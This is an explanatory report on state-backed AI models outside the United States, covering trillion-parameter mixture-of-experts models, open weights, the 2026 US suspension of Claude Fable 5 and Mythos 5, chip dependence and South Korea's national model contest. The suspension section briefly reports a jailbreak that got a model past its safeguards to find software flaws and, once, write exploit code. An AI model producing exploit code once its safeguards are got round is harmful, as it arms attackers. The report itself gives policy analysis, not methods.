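# National frontier AI models outside the United States: what trillion-parameter models cost and what they mean for safety

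## What makes a model national, frontier and trillion-parameter

A national AI model is a large AI model that a country builds under its own control, with state money or backing, for strategic as well as commercial reasons. Governments including those of South Korea, Japan, India, Canada, France and China fund such models, invest in the companies that make them or support them in other ways. Several of these models have about a trillion parameters. Politicians usually call this work "sovereign AI", a loose term for the goal of having AI chips, models or data under domestic control.

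The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a Sovereign AI Index of these efforts. Its report *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted 185 projects worldwide in June 2026. About a third of them concern models, and most of the rest are data centres and supercomputers. Countries with a model project mostly adapt a model that someone else has trained. Twenty-one projects train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, and CNAS places all 21 below the frontier.

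### Parameters, tokens and training

Most of these are large language models, which take in text and produce text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. The model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, the fixed procedure for combining those numbers with the incoming tokens. A computer follows this procedure to calculate a probability for every possible next token from the text so far.

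Training sets the values of a model's parameters. The developer starts with random values, which produce gibberish, then has the model predict each next token in real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely, repeating this over trillions of tokens. For A.X K1, a model partly funded by the South Korean government, the telecoms company SK Telecom used about 10 trillion tokens and ran between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, according to CNAS. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Training from scratch means starting from random parameters rather than from another developer's model.

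After this first pass, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a useful one. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. SK Telecom used post-training to give A.X K1 two modes, one that works through a problem at length before answering and one that answers immediately.

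Developers can also train a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, which is called distillation. This makes the term "from scratch" ambiguous, because a model can start from random weights and still get much of its skill from a competitor's model.

### What the trillion counts

Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, previewed its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), citing Mistral's technical documentation, reports that the model has 1.05 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Total parameters are all the numbers in the model, and active parameters are the ones used to process any single token.

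The two figures differ so much because Large 4 is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, the developer splits much of the network into parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. Large 4 has 128 experts. Each step uses four of them, plus one shared expert that processes every token, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains. The experts' specialisations emerge in training rather than being assigned.

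Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs. The next token may go to any of the 128 experts, so the chips must hold all of them in memory. Active parameters determine the computation per token. Large 4 needs less computation per token than a dense model of 70 billion parameters, but fifteen times as much memory at the same numerical precision. Every example in its model card (the fact sheet that comes with the download) uses eight graphics processors at once.

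Even the active parameter count depends on which layers are included. At the full release of Large 4, news.at and menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* both gave 52 billion, not 49 billion. Mistral AI publishes two counts for a smaller model, Mistral Small 4. It has 6 billion active parameters, or 8 billion with the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back. The same choice probably explains the two figures for Large 4, although Mistral also revised the model between preview and release.

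Other recent models have a similar structure. The table's entry for Large 4's predecessor comes from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The entry for GLM 5.3 Flash, a model by the Beijing company Z.ai that Mistral resells, comes from Mistral AI's *Changelog*.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI, France | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
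| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI, France | 1,050 billion | 49 billion | 4.7% |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 519 billion | 33 billion | 6.4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai, China | 320 billion | 18 billion | 5.6% |

Between Mistral's Large 3 and Large 4, the total parameter count grew by 56 percent and the active count by about 20 percent. Mistral passed the trillion mark mostly by adding parameters without using many more of them for each token. The larger total gives the model more room to store what was in its training text. But training computation grows with the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, so "trillion-parameter" is a poor guide to the cost of training the model or producing each answer.

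### Frontier is a date

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the best available anywhere at a given date. An unchanged model can lose that status when someone releases a better one. A developer that stays some months behind the frontier is a follower, and its lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best model and appearing in the follower's.

Mistral's Large 4 is an example of a large model that is not at the frontier. According to CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*, Mistral told reporters that the model is "closing the gap with frontier models" in fields such as coding and finance, which implies that it is still behind them. The analysis firm Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index. Mistral says that Large 4 has the highest score on this index of any Western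 model with open weights, but that open Chinese models rank above it.

Mistral told customers that Large 4 beats even closed frontier models at locating objects in images, Exame reported. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that the model is ahead of Chinese models on "certain aspects, including cyber", without naming the models or the tests. All of the scores published at release came from Mistral. Even if they hold up, a lead at locating objects in images does not by itself meet the definition, which requires general capability.

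A model can also become more capable without getting larger. Mistral said, as menow.fr reported, that the version of Large 4 it released for download at the end of October was better than the preview at coding and defensive cybersecurity. That version still had about 1.05 trillion parameters. Cleaner data, more training tokens and longer post-training can all produce such improvements.

Developers use the word "frontier" loosely. In December 2025, Mistral AI announced that Large 3 "joins the ranks of frontier instruction-fine-tuned open-source models". Many models can be called frontier if the category is narrow enough.

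### Open weights

Customers of most leading American models send requests to the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API), and the developer can change the model, raise the price or cut off access. A developer that releases open weights publishes the model's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model. Mistral released open weights for Large 4 on 29 October 2026.

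"Open-source" is often the wrong name for such models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models called open-source come with weights but without a full account of the data and training process. Mistral did not share the training data for its previous generation of models either, according to HWSW's *Mindenen is futnak a francia Mistral új AI-modelljei*. Licences also vary. SK Telecom released A.X K1 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits any commercial use. Mistral lets people modify Large 4 and use it commercially, but companies need a separate agreement to sell access to it as a service.

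Open weights give a government an option between buying a model and building one. The cheapest way to get a language model is to pay per token through a foreign API. A private copy from a commercial vendor, run inside a government-approved data centre, protects the data better. The state can also continue training an open-weight model on national texts. Lu and colleagues describe this as far cheaper than starting from scratch, while still leaving the government in full control of the adapted weights. Training from scratch costs the most and gives the most control, including over the choice of training text.

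Most countries seem content with less than that. CNAS finds that, for models, they understand sovereignty as the ability to run, modify and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign firm's API or licence terms. A ministry that downloaded Large 4 for its own staff would meet that standard or come very close, but a national cloud company would need Mistral's permission to sell the model to local businesses.

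### Five tests of being national

The CNAS index requires a project to be "a government-backed AI initiative tied explicitly to national strategic interests" and to have substantial public money behind it, spent domestically on computing, models or data. CNAS acknowledges that no consensus definition exists. Its own definition covers supercomputers as well as models. It is useful for counting programmes but less so for judging how far a country controls a particular model, because public money can go into a model that starts from foreign weights and runs on foreign chips. Five narrower questions help to assess that control.

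- Who owns the developer? Lu and colleagues look past legal form to control: a ministry, a university, a state company or a private firm can all build a government's model, so long as the government has enough influence to make national objectives prevail.
- Where did the training take place? A state can protect, inspect or commandeer computers on its own soil. It can do none of this with rented ones abroad.
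- Did the developer train from scratch? If so, it has shown that it could do it again should foreign models become unavailable. The line is hard to draw, and South Korea's programme ran into a public dispute over how many foreign components a home-grown model may contain.
- Whose chips does the model run on? For almost everyone the answer is Nvidia's, which leaves future supply subject to American export policy.
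- Whose law governs it? The developer answers to the courts where it has its seat, and whoever runs a downloaded copy answers to the courts where the servers stand.

Hardly any model passes every test. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term, and notes that even the United States relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from overseas. A profile of which tests each model passes is therefore more useful than a yes-or-no label. Three awkward cases show how much these profiles differ.

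Mistral's Large 4 is a national model only in a limited sense, and "European" describes it better than "French". Mistral is a private company, and much of its money comes from outside France. The Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, ASML, led its funding round in September 2025 and put in about €1.3 billion, HWSW reported. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the €3 billion round a year later. Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch in its own data centres in Europe, on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. By that account, the training was domestic to Europe but not necessarily to France, and the chips were American. French and EU law govern Mistral, and the French state's influence comes more from that legal authority and from being a customer than from ownership. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to supply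 AI to public administrations, with hosting in European data centres and a supervisory board of European nationals.

Viettel, a telecoms group owned by Vietnam's Ministry of National Defence, is developing Vietnamese language models by adapting the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron models, according to Việt Nam News' *Viettel partners with NVIDIA to build sovereign AI ecosystem* (2026). Viettel trains them on Vietnamese texts it selected, using 22 Nvidia DGX B200 systems in domestic data centres. The project is therefore owned and located in Vietnam and subject to Vietnamese law, but it relies on foreign chips.

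It is harder to tell whether Viettel trains from scratch, because the public description fits two possibilities. Viettel may have borrowed only Nemotron's architecture, meaning the model's design, and trained every parameter itself from random starting values, which would still count as training from scratch. Or it may have started with Nemotron's trained weights, in which case most of what its models can do comes from Nvidia's training run, and Viettel has not yet shown that it could carry out such a run itself. Nvidia's engineers hold workshops for Viettel on training and fine-tuning, and Lu and colleagues classify Vietnam's approach as a hybrid of building and buying. The Nemotron-3 model that Việt Nam News describes has a little over 30 billion parameters, about a thirty-fifth of Large 4's total. So a model can be national in several respects while being far from a trillion parameters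 or the frontier.

Most of China's leading laboratories, including Z.ai and the e-commerce group Alibaba, are also private companies, so a strict ownership test would exclude them. Control is a better test. Chinese law governs these companies, and the Chinese state has more ways to steer them than France has to steer Mistral. China is also the only country outside the United States with a realistic prospect of running large models on its own chips. A model can still be developed under one country's law and offered as a service under another's. Since August 2026, for example, the French company Mistral has sold access to Z.ai's GLM 5.3 alongside its own models.

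China belongs in any account of national models outside the United States, but its position differs from that of the middle powers, the states other than China and the United States with enough wealth and skill to matter in AI. According to an estimate that CNAS uses, the United States and China together hold about 90 percent of the computing power needed for frontier AI. No middle power can match China's resources, but Chinese laboratories show how far a well-funded follower can get. They had already scored higher on the Intelligence Index than Mistral had with a trillion parameters.

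## Why governments want a model of their own

The usual case for a national model is that depending on someone else's is dangerous. A country that runs its banks, hospitals and army on foreign AI may one day lose it, and the loss would be worse the more they rely on it. Step by step, the argument goes:

1. Frontier AI will matter greatly to the economy and to defence.
2. A foreign government or company can withdraw access to it.
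3. No substitute will be good enough.
4. So a state needs a model of its own.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sets out a version of this argument with a more demanding conclusion, that the state needs a frontier model however much it costs. Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says that critics dispute the argument's premises but not its logic, and he counts himself among those critics.

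For years the risk of withdrawal was theoretical. In June 2026 the US government provided a real case.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that month. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they are two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse, including hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations.

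At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence from his department before letting any foreign national use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relied on a copy that Bloomberg News had seen. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

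Anthropic and the government give different reasons for the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials seemed to have learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said the method had exposed a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*, the method came from researchers at Amazon, and in one instance the model also wrote code showing how an attacker might exploit a flaw.

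Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, gave the government's fuller account at a House committee hearing in July. A member asked him about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler answered that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) and said it followed from the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

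On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick for the technical evidence. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asked whether other models still in public use, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. The answer matters to other countries too, because a capability already available elsewhere is much harder to withhold from them.

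### The legal power behind the order

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

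Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). An order covering every foreign national had no precedent.

The law may not reach that far. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, even on American soil, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a release is a stretch. The department could respond that users can distil the model, so access gradually gives the technology away. But the essay points out that the rules on releases to foreigners exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software,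 even though engineers can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. The department had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, Mayer Brown notes, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Foreign governments can take little comfort from the legal doubts about the order, because Anthropic switched the models off within hours and courts work much more slowly.

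The department lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

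As concessions, Anthropic added filters to block more of the potentially harmful cybersecurity requests and promised the government access to future models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. Republic World reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

### Who lost access, and how governments reacted

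Every Fable 5 user, inside and outside the United States, lost access to the model. Fewer users lost access to Mythos 5, but they included organisations that wanted it to defend against hackers. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets vetted companies and institutions look for software flaws before attackers find them. On 2 June, the programme had added about 150 members in 15 countries. *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026) lists four of the South Korean members: Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body. All four had their credentials, but none had started actively using the model.

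Between 26 and 30 June, selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 while these Korean ones could not. During those four days, the episode came closest to the dependence argument's prediction that Americans would keep a capability their allies had lost.

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. On 15 June Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported. She asked for cooperation on powerful models and urged the EU to move quickly on measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. RUSI's *Gatekeeping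 the Frontier* records that French President Emmanuel Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Évian during the suspension.

South Korea also combined diplomacy with calls for self-reliance. The science ministry said it was calmly establishing the facts. On 18 June its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who is also deputy prime minister, cited the American controls and said Korea's own technological capabilities were "more important than ever", according to Bloomingbit's *South Korea Recasts Strategic Technology Priorities*. The government was also working with Anthropic, which on the same day added details of a memorandum of understanding between them to the announcement of its new Seoul office.

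The US government soon delayed another model. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step before a broader release within weeks. An executive order from early June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which partners get it first. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the scheme. For other countries, such delays may matter more than another sudden shutdown, because they give American officials a regular say in when new models reach foreign users.

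### Do the premises hold?

Governments already act as if frontier AI matters for security. The US government treated Mythos 5 as something hostile intelligence services could use, and Korea's largest companies joined Glasswing to protect their software. Early access is especially valuable in software security because attackers and defenders are searching for the same flaws.

The evidence for the wider economy is weaker. Fable 5's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, and a ministry that uses AI to summarise documents can probably manage without the best model for 18 days, or even a year. Leicht's premise is mostly a forecast of systems so powerful that their owners rival states, and a short suspension in 2026 cannot test that.

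The suspension proves that the United States can cut off its allies overnight, without warning or explanation, but not that it would do so deliberately or for long. Leicht describes the rest of the world as "collateral damage" of a domestic decision, in which officials chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. That is only partly reassuring, because an ally has less leverage over a government that has not considered it than over one that wants something from it.

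Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, American customers lost the models too and had reason to want them back. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future ban could spare Americans, and there would be less domestic pressure to end it.

Whether a substitute is good enough depends on the task. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, substitutes already existed for that task, but they may not exist for harder work. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* concludes that no British model competes with Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that the gap will not close quickly. Open-weight models are the obvious fallback, but The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the suspension against counting on companies to keep releasing them.

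The third premise also creates a difficulty for most national programmes. If only a frontier model is good enough, their models are not, since CNAS places every from-scratch project it tracks below the frontier. If a model below the frontier is good enough, a government can often download one for free. To justify training its own, it has to show that its model would serve its purposes better than the free ones, or that developers will stop releasing free ones.

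Leicht avoids this difficulty by asking for a frontier model, but he thinks no single middle power could pay for it. Ha Jung-woo, a former AI adviser to South Korea's president, made a more modest argument after the suspension, saying that countries should cooperate globally but also have their own capabilities "for when things go wrong". On this view, a national model is insurance. It has to keep essential services running during a cut-off, which it can do without matching the model the country lost. This is the most defensible form of the argument, but it justifies much less spending than a race to the frontier would need.

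The Decoder reported that European researchers drew opposite lessons from the same events. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said Europe must develop and run capable models itself. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute also sees dependence as a problem, but he thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos. He would instead secure access through contracts, tie them to investment in data centres and back them with credible trade threats.

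### From models to chips

The main objection to the dependence argument is that a national model only shifts the dependence to the chips needed to train and run it. CNAS makes this point about national data centres, which in its view shift a country's exposure "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another".

Of the 185 sovereign AI projects that CNAS tracks, more than three-fifths have at least one disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of those involve a US company, so about half of all the projects have a declared American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects, and the real share may be higher because some projects have not disclosed which chips they will use. However, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose slightly between April and the summer of 2026, from 31 to 37 percent.

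Few countries could reduce this dependence by spending more. CNAS finds that the ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent of all disclosed investment in sovereign AI, and that the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total is rarely more than a few hundred million dollars. These totals overstate actual spending because CNAS counts announced plans as well as money already spent.

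Computing power is just as concentrated. The United States and China together had 90 percent of it, and the United States alone had more than half, according to data that the research group Epoch AI published in June 2025. The data are more than a year old, and many countries have announced new data centres since, but so have American companies.

Supporters of national models can fairly reply that chips are harder to take back than a service. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for the whole world in an evening. A chip in a data centre near Seoul keeps working after an export ban, and so does a model stored on it. The owner would lose new deliveries, and possibly repairs and software updates, but its position would worsen over months and years, which leaves time to negotiate or find another supplier.

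How quickly a US restriction would disrupt a country's AI computing depends on who owns and runs the machines. SK Telecom bought the Nvidia chips for A.X K1 itself. The American company Oracle supplies and runs Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government AI cloud, which uses more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. An order from Washington to Oracle could disrupt that service much sooner than SK Telecom's machines would wear out under an export ban.

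But the reply is a better argument for owning chips than for training a model. A government can get the same protection against a sudden cut-off by running a downloaded open-weight model in its own data centre. The reply is also weak when a state wants to be at the frontier, because staying there means continually buying new chips, and a seller can stop those sales at any time.

### Other reasons to build

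Dependence is not the only motive. CNAS also lists security, the economy and culture, and many programmes combine several of them.

**Defence and secret data.** Governments want AI for military and intelligence work, and they do not want to send secrets to a foreign company's computers. Abu Dhabi's cloud is meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate, according to Deloitte, a consultancy working on the project, which is quoted on Nvidia's blog. Vietnam's defence ministry owns a model developer, Viettel. Secrecy is a strong reason to keep the computers at home and under guard, but a weaker reason to train a model, since a downloaded model running on those computers would be just as private. A defence ministry might still worry that a foreign developer had hidden unwanted behaviour in the weights, and training a model from scratch would address that risk more directly.

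**Language and culture.** SK Telecom designed A.X K1 for the Korean language and culture, and trained it partly on Korean documents. In its technical report, the company connects this work to reducing reliance on foreign proprietary models. Most countries instead adapt an open-weight model, and of the 25 projects that name their starting point, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. Training from scratch lets a developer choose how the model splits Korean words into tokens, but good local text is useful under either approach. Only 9 percent of the projects in the CNAS index are about data, which suggests that language does not attract most of the money.

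**Industry and jobs.** South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers. Its budget minister, Park Hong-keun, said that "technology is now national competitiveness", and the government promised priority funding for key research projects in ten sectors, including AI. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, speaks of wider access to AI innovation as well as technological independence. One Spanish project will offer companies and research centres free support and a supercomputer for health research.

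Such programmes can train engineers and attract investment, and those benefits could last even if the model is mediocre. But training a large model may not be the best way to get them. A country might gain more by helping its companies use existing AI, and much of the money for a large training run goes abroad to pay for chips.

**Bargaining power.** A buyer with an alternative can refuse bad terms. Britain's science secretary, Liz Kendall, comes close to this motive when she describes the aim of AI sovereignty as "reducing over-dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities" (quoted by Mishcon de Reya). A national model gives a government this power only if the seller believes the country could switch to it, which again depends on how good the model is. Some countries have stronger forms of leverage. After the suspension, experts urged Seoul to use its position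 in the chip supply chain as well as develop its own model, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026).

### Nvidia's interest

Nvidia promotes sovereign AI and sells the chips for it, which gives governments a reason to treat its advice with caution. The company features Abu Dhabi's cloud on its blog and trains Viettel's engineers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited South Korea around the time of the suspension, and Digital Today reported that the trip led to several partnerships between Nvidia and Korean companies. If ten countries each build a data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies, Nvidia can sell chips to all ten, and it profits whether or not the models they train are any good.

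Nvidia's interest in selling chips does not make the dependence argument wrong, because officials in Brussels and Seoul were responding to something the US government had actually done. But that interest is a reason to look closely at how programmes spend their money. Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the projects that CNAS tracks, and governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Hardware may well be the right place to start, since a model is useless without it. But a government that buys chips before deciding what it needs a model for helps Nvidia without yet knowing whether the purchase meets its own needs.

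## What countries are building

Governments that want a national model mostly pay someone else to build it. South Korea runs a contest between companies, Japan funds a consortium, India subsidises the computing power that start-ups rent, and Canada is buying shares in a single company. These arrangements differ in how early the government has to pick a developer and in what it owns if the model succeeds.

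### South Korea's contest

South Korea launched a project in June 2025 to build national foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The government wanted a Korean model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

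South Korea runs its project as a tournament. The government gives several teams chips, data and money for researchers, evaluates their models about every six months, drops the weakest team and shifts that team's resources to the others. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the total budget at about $350 million and calls it a rounding error next to the spending of American laboratories.

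In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five of the fifteen consortia that had applied. They were led by Naver Cloud (part of the company behind the country's best-known search engine), LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and distributed them to the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly on books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use. It offered each team about $1.4 million more to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

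A contest suits a government that does not know which developer is best, because the government can look at working models before committing most of its money. But the early rounds spread scarce chips across teams that will later drop out.

The plan was to cut the field from five teams to four, then three, then two, but in January 2026 the ministry went straight from five to three. Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) that LG AI Research came first, with the top scores from benchmarks, experts and users. As expected, the ministry eliminated NC AI, which came last. It also eliminated Naver, for a reason unrelated to its score.

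### Naver's borrowed encoders

Naver's model could process images and sound as well as text. It used encoders, separate neural networks that convert images or recordings into numbers the language model can process. Naver took its vision and audio encoders from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

The rules had not made clear whether this was allowed. According to Kan and colleagues, the government settled the matter only after the teams had submitted their models. Teams could use a foreign architecture but had to train every component from scratch themselves, even the auxiliary ones. Naver replied that it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the government refused to reinstate the company.

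Allowing borrowed designs but not borrowed weights makes sense if the purpose is to prove that Korean engineers can rebuild the whole system without foreign help. It has less to do with the risk of losing access to foreign models, since Alibaba cannot switch off encoders that Naver has already downloaded.

The project suffered somewhat because the rule was announced after the submissions. The ministry opened an extra round to fill the empty place, but Naver and NC AI declined to return, and Kakao, an internet company that had missed the original shortlist, also declined to take part. An unnamed start-up official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Naver's removal had strengthened the view of the project as "a contest of mutual accusations". The place eventually went to Motif Technologies, a start-up that spun out of the Korean AI software company Moreh in February 2025.

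### Motif's elimination

The four remaining teams published their entries in July 2026: LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, Upstage's Solar Open2, SK Telecom's A.X K2 (the successor to A.X K1) and Motif's Motif 3. The ministry eliminated Motif on 18 August, even though Motif 3 had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The ministry acknowledged that this score ranked the model tenth in the world and made it the highest-scoring model at the time from any country other than the United States and China.

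This could happen because of how the ministry scored the teams. In the second round it awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user evaluations, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The weights for the first round are less certain, though Kan and colleagues report the same split. The ministry published averages and the gap between the best and worst teams, but not the rankings.

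| Category | Maximum | Average score | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert assessments | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User evaluations | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Benchmarks were worth the most points but did not separate the teams much. The top team on benchmarks finished at most four points ahead of the weakest, and it could fall up to 7.4 points behind rivals in the other two categories. Motif may not have come top on benchmarks, since the ministry's own benchmark score may have differed from the Artificial Analysis ranking.

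Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, said that Motif had "outstanding technological capabilities" but had done somewhat worse than the others on usability and applicability. The ministry praised SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments and its results in mathematics and Korean. It praised Upstage for building its model into the web portal Daum and working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip company. It rated LG highly for reliability and risk management.

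These criteria rewarded usefulness in Korea, but the project's stated target was 95 percent of the performance of the world's best models. The ministry dropped the team that had come closest to that target on the best-known index. There is still a reasonable case for the criteria, because a national model that nobody uses will not keep a hospital running during a cut-off, and a start-up with a good test score may have no way of reaching the public.

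The three remaining contenders are competing for two places. The ministry increased their support from around 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second half.

### The larger Korean programme

The ministry had begun to doubt that the contest was big enough before it eliminated Motif. In May and June it consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who reportedly agreed that Korea needed investment on an entirely different scale, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. In August Ryu said that the contestants had narrowed the gap to the best models since the first round, but in October he said that it had widened since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April.

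The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, first mentioned a separate "frontier AI" programme in July, with a budget of more than 3.5 trillion won. By September the budget had grown to 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion and roughly ten times that of the contest. The budget proposal that the cabinet approved on 1 September set aside most of this, 3.85 trillion won, for 10,000 chips of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation, and 800 billion won for high-quality training data, according to 서 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The data would come to about a trillion tokens, a tenth of what SK Telecom used for A.X K1, so the purchase can supplement a training set but not replace one.

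At the end of September, Nam reported that the government was reviewing whether to hold the contest's final evaluation. On 2 October Ryu confirmed that both the contest and the new programme would go ahead. The contest will concentrate on models for particular industries and practical uses, and the new programme will try to catch up with the leaders.

Under the new programme, the government will buy equity in the companies instead of giving them support, so that the public can share in any returns, and the companies will have to match its investment with private funds, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). One option is a special purpose company created for the project, which could bring together several of the country's top developers. Ryu said the contestants had told the ministry that they would have to pool resources in this way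 to compete at the frontier.

Despite its name, the programme aims to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. That is more ambitious than anything Korea has built so far, but it is still an attempt to catch up. Critics asked how the programme would differ from a contest that already aimed at 95 percent of frontier performance. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) found that the division of work between the programme and the contest was still uncertain in October.

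South Korea's National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The science ministry will spend 9.4 trillion won on AI, including 4.6 trillion won on GPUs, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The 4.6 trillion won is close to what the September proposal set aside for chips and data, which suggests that parliament left the frontier programme largely intact. We can't be sure, because the ministry published only about two pages of outline on the final budget, according to SBS News' *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*.

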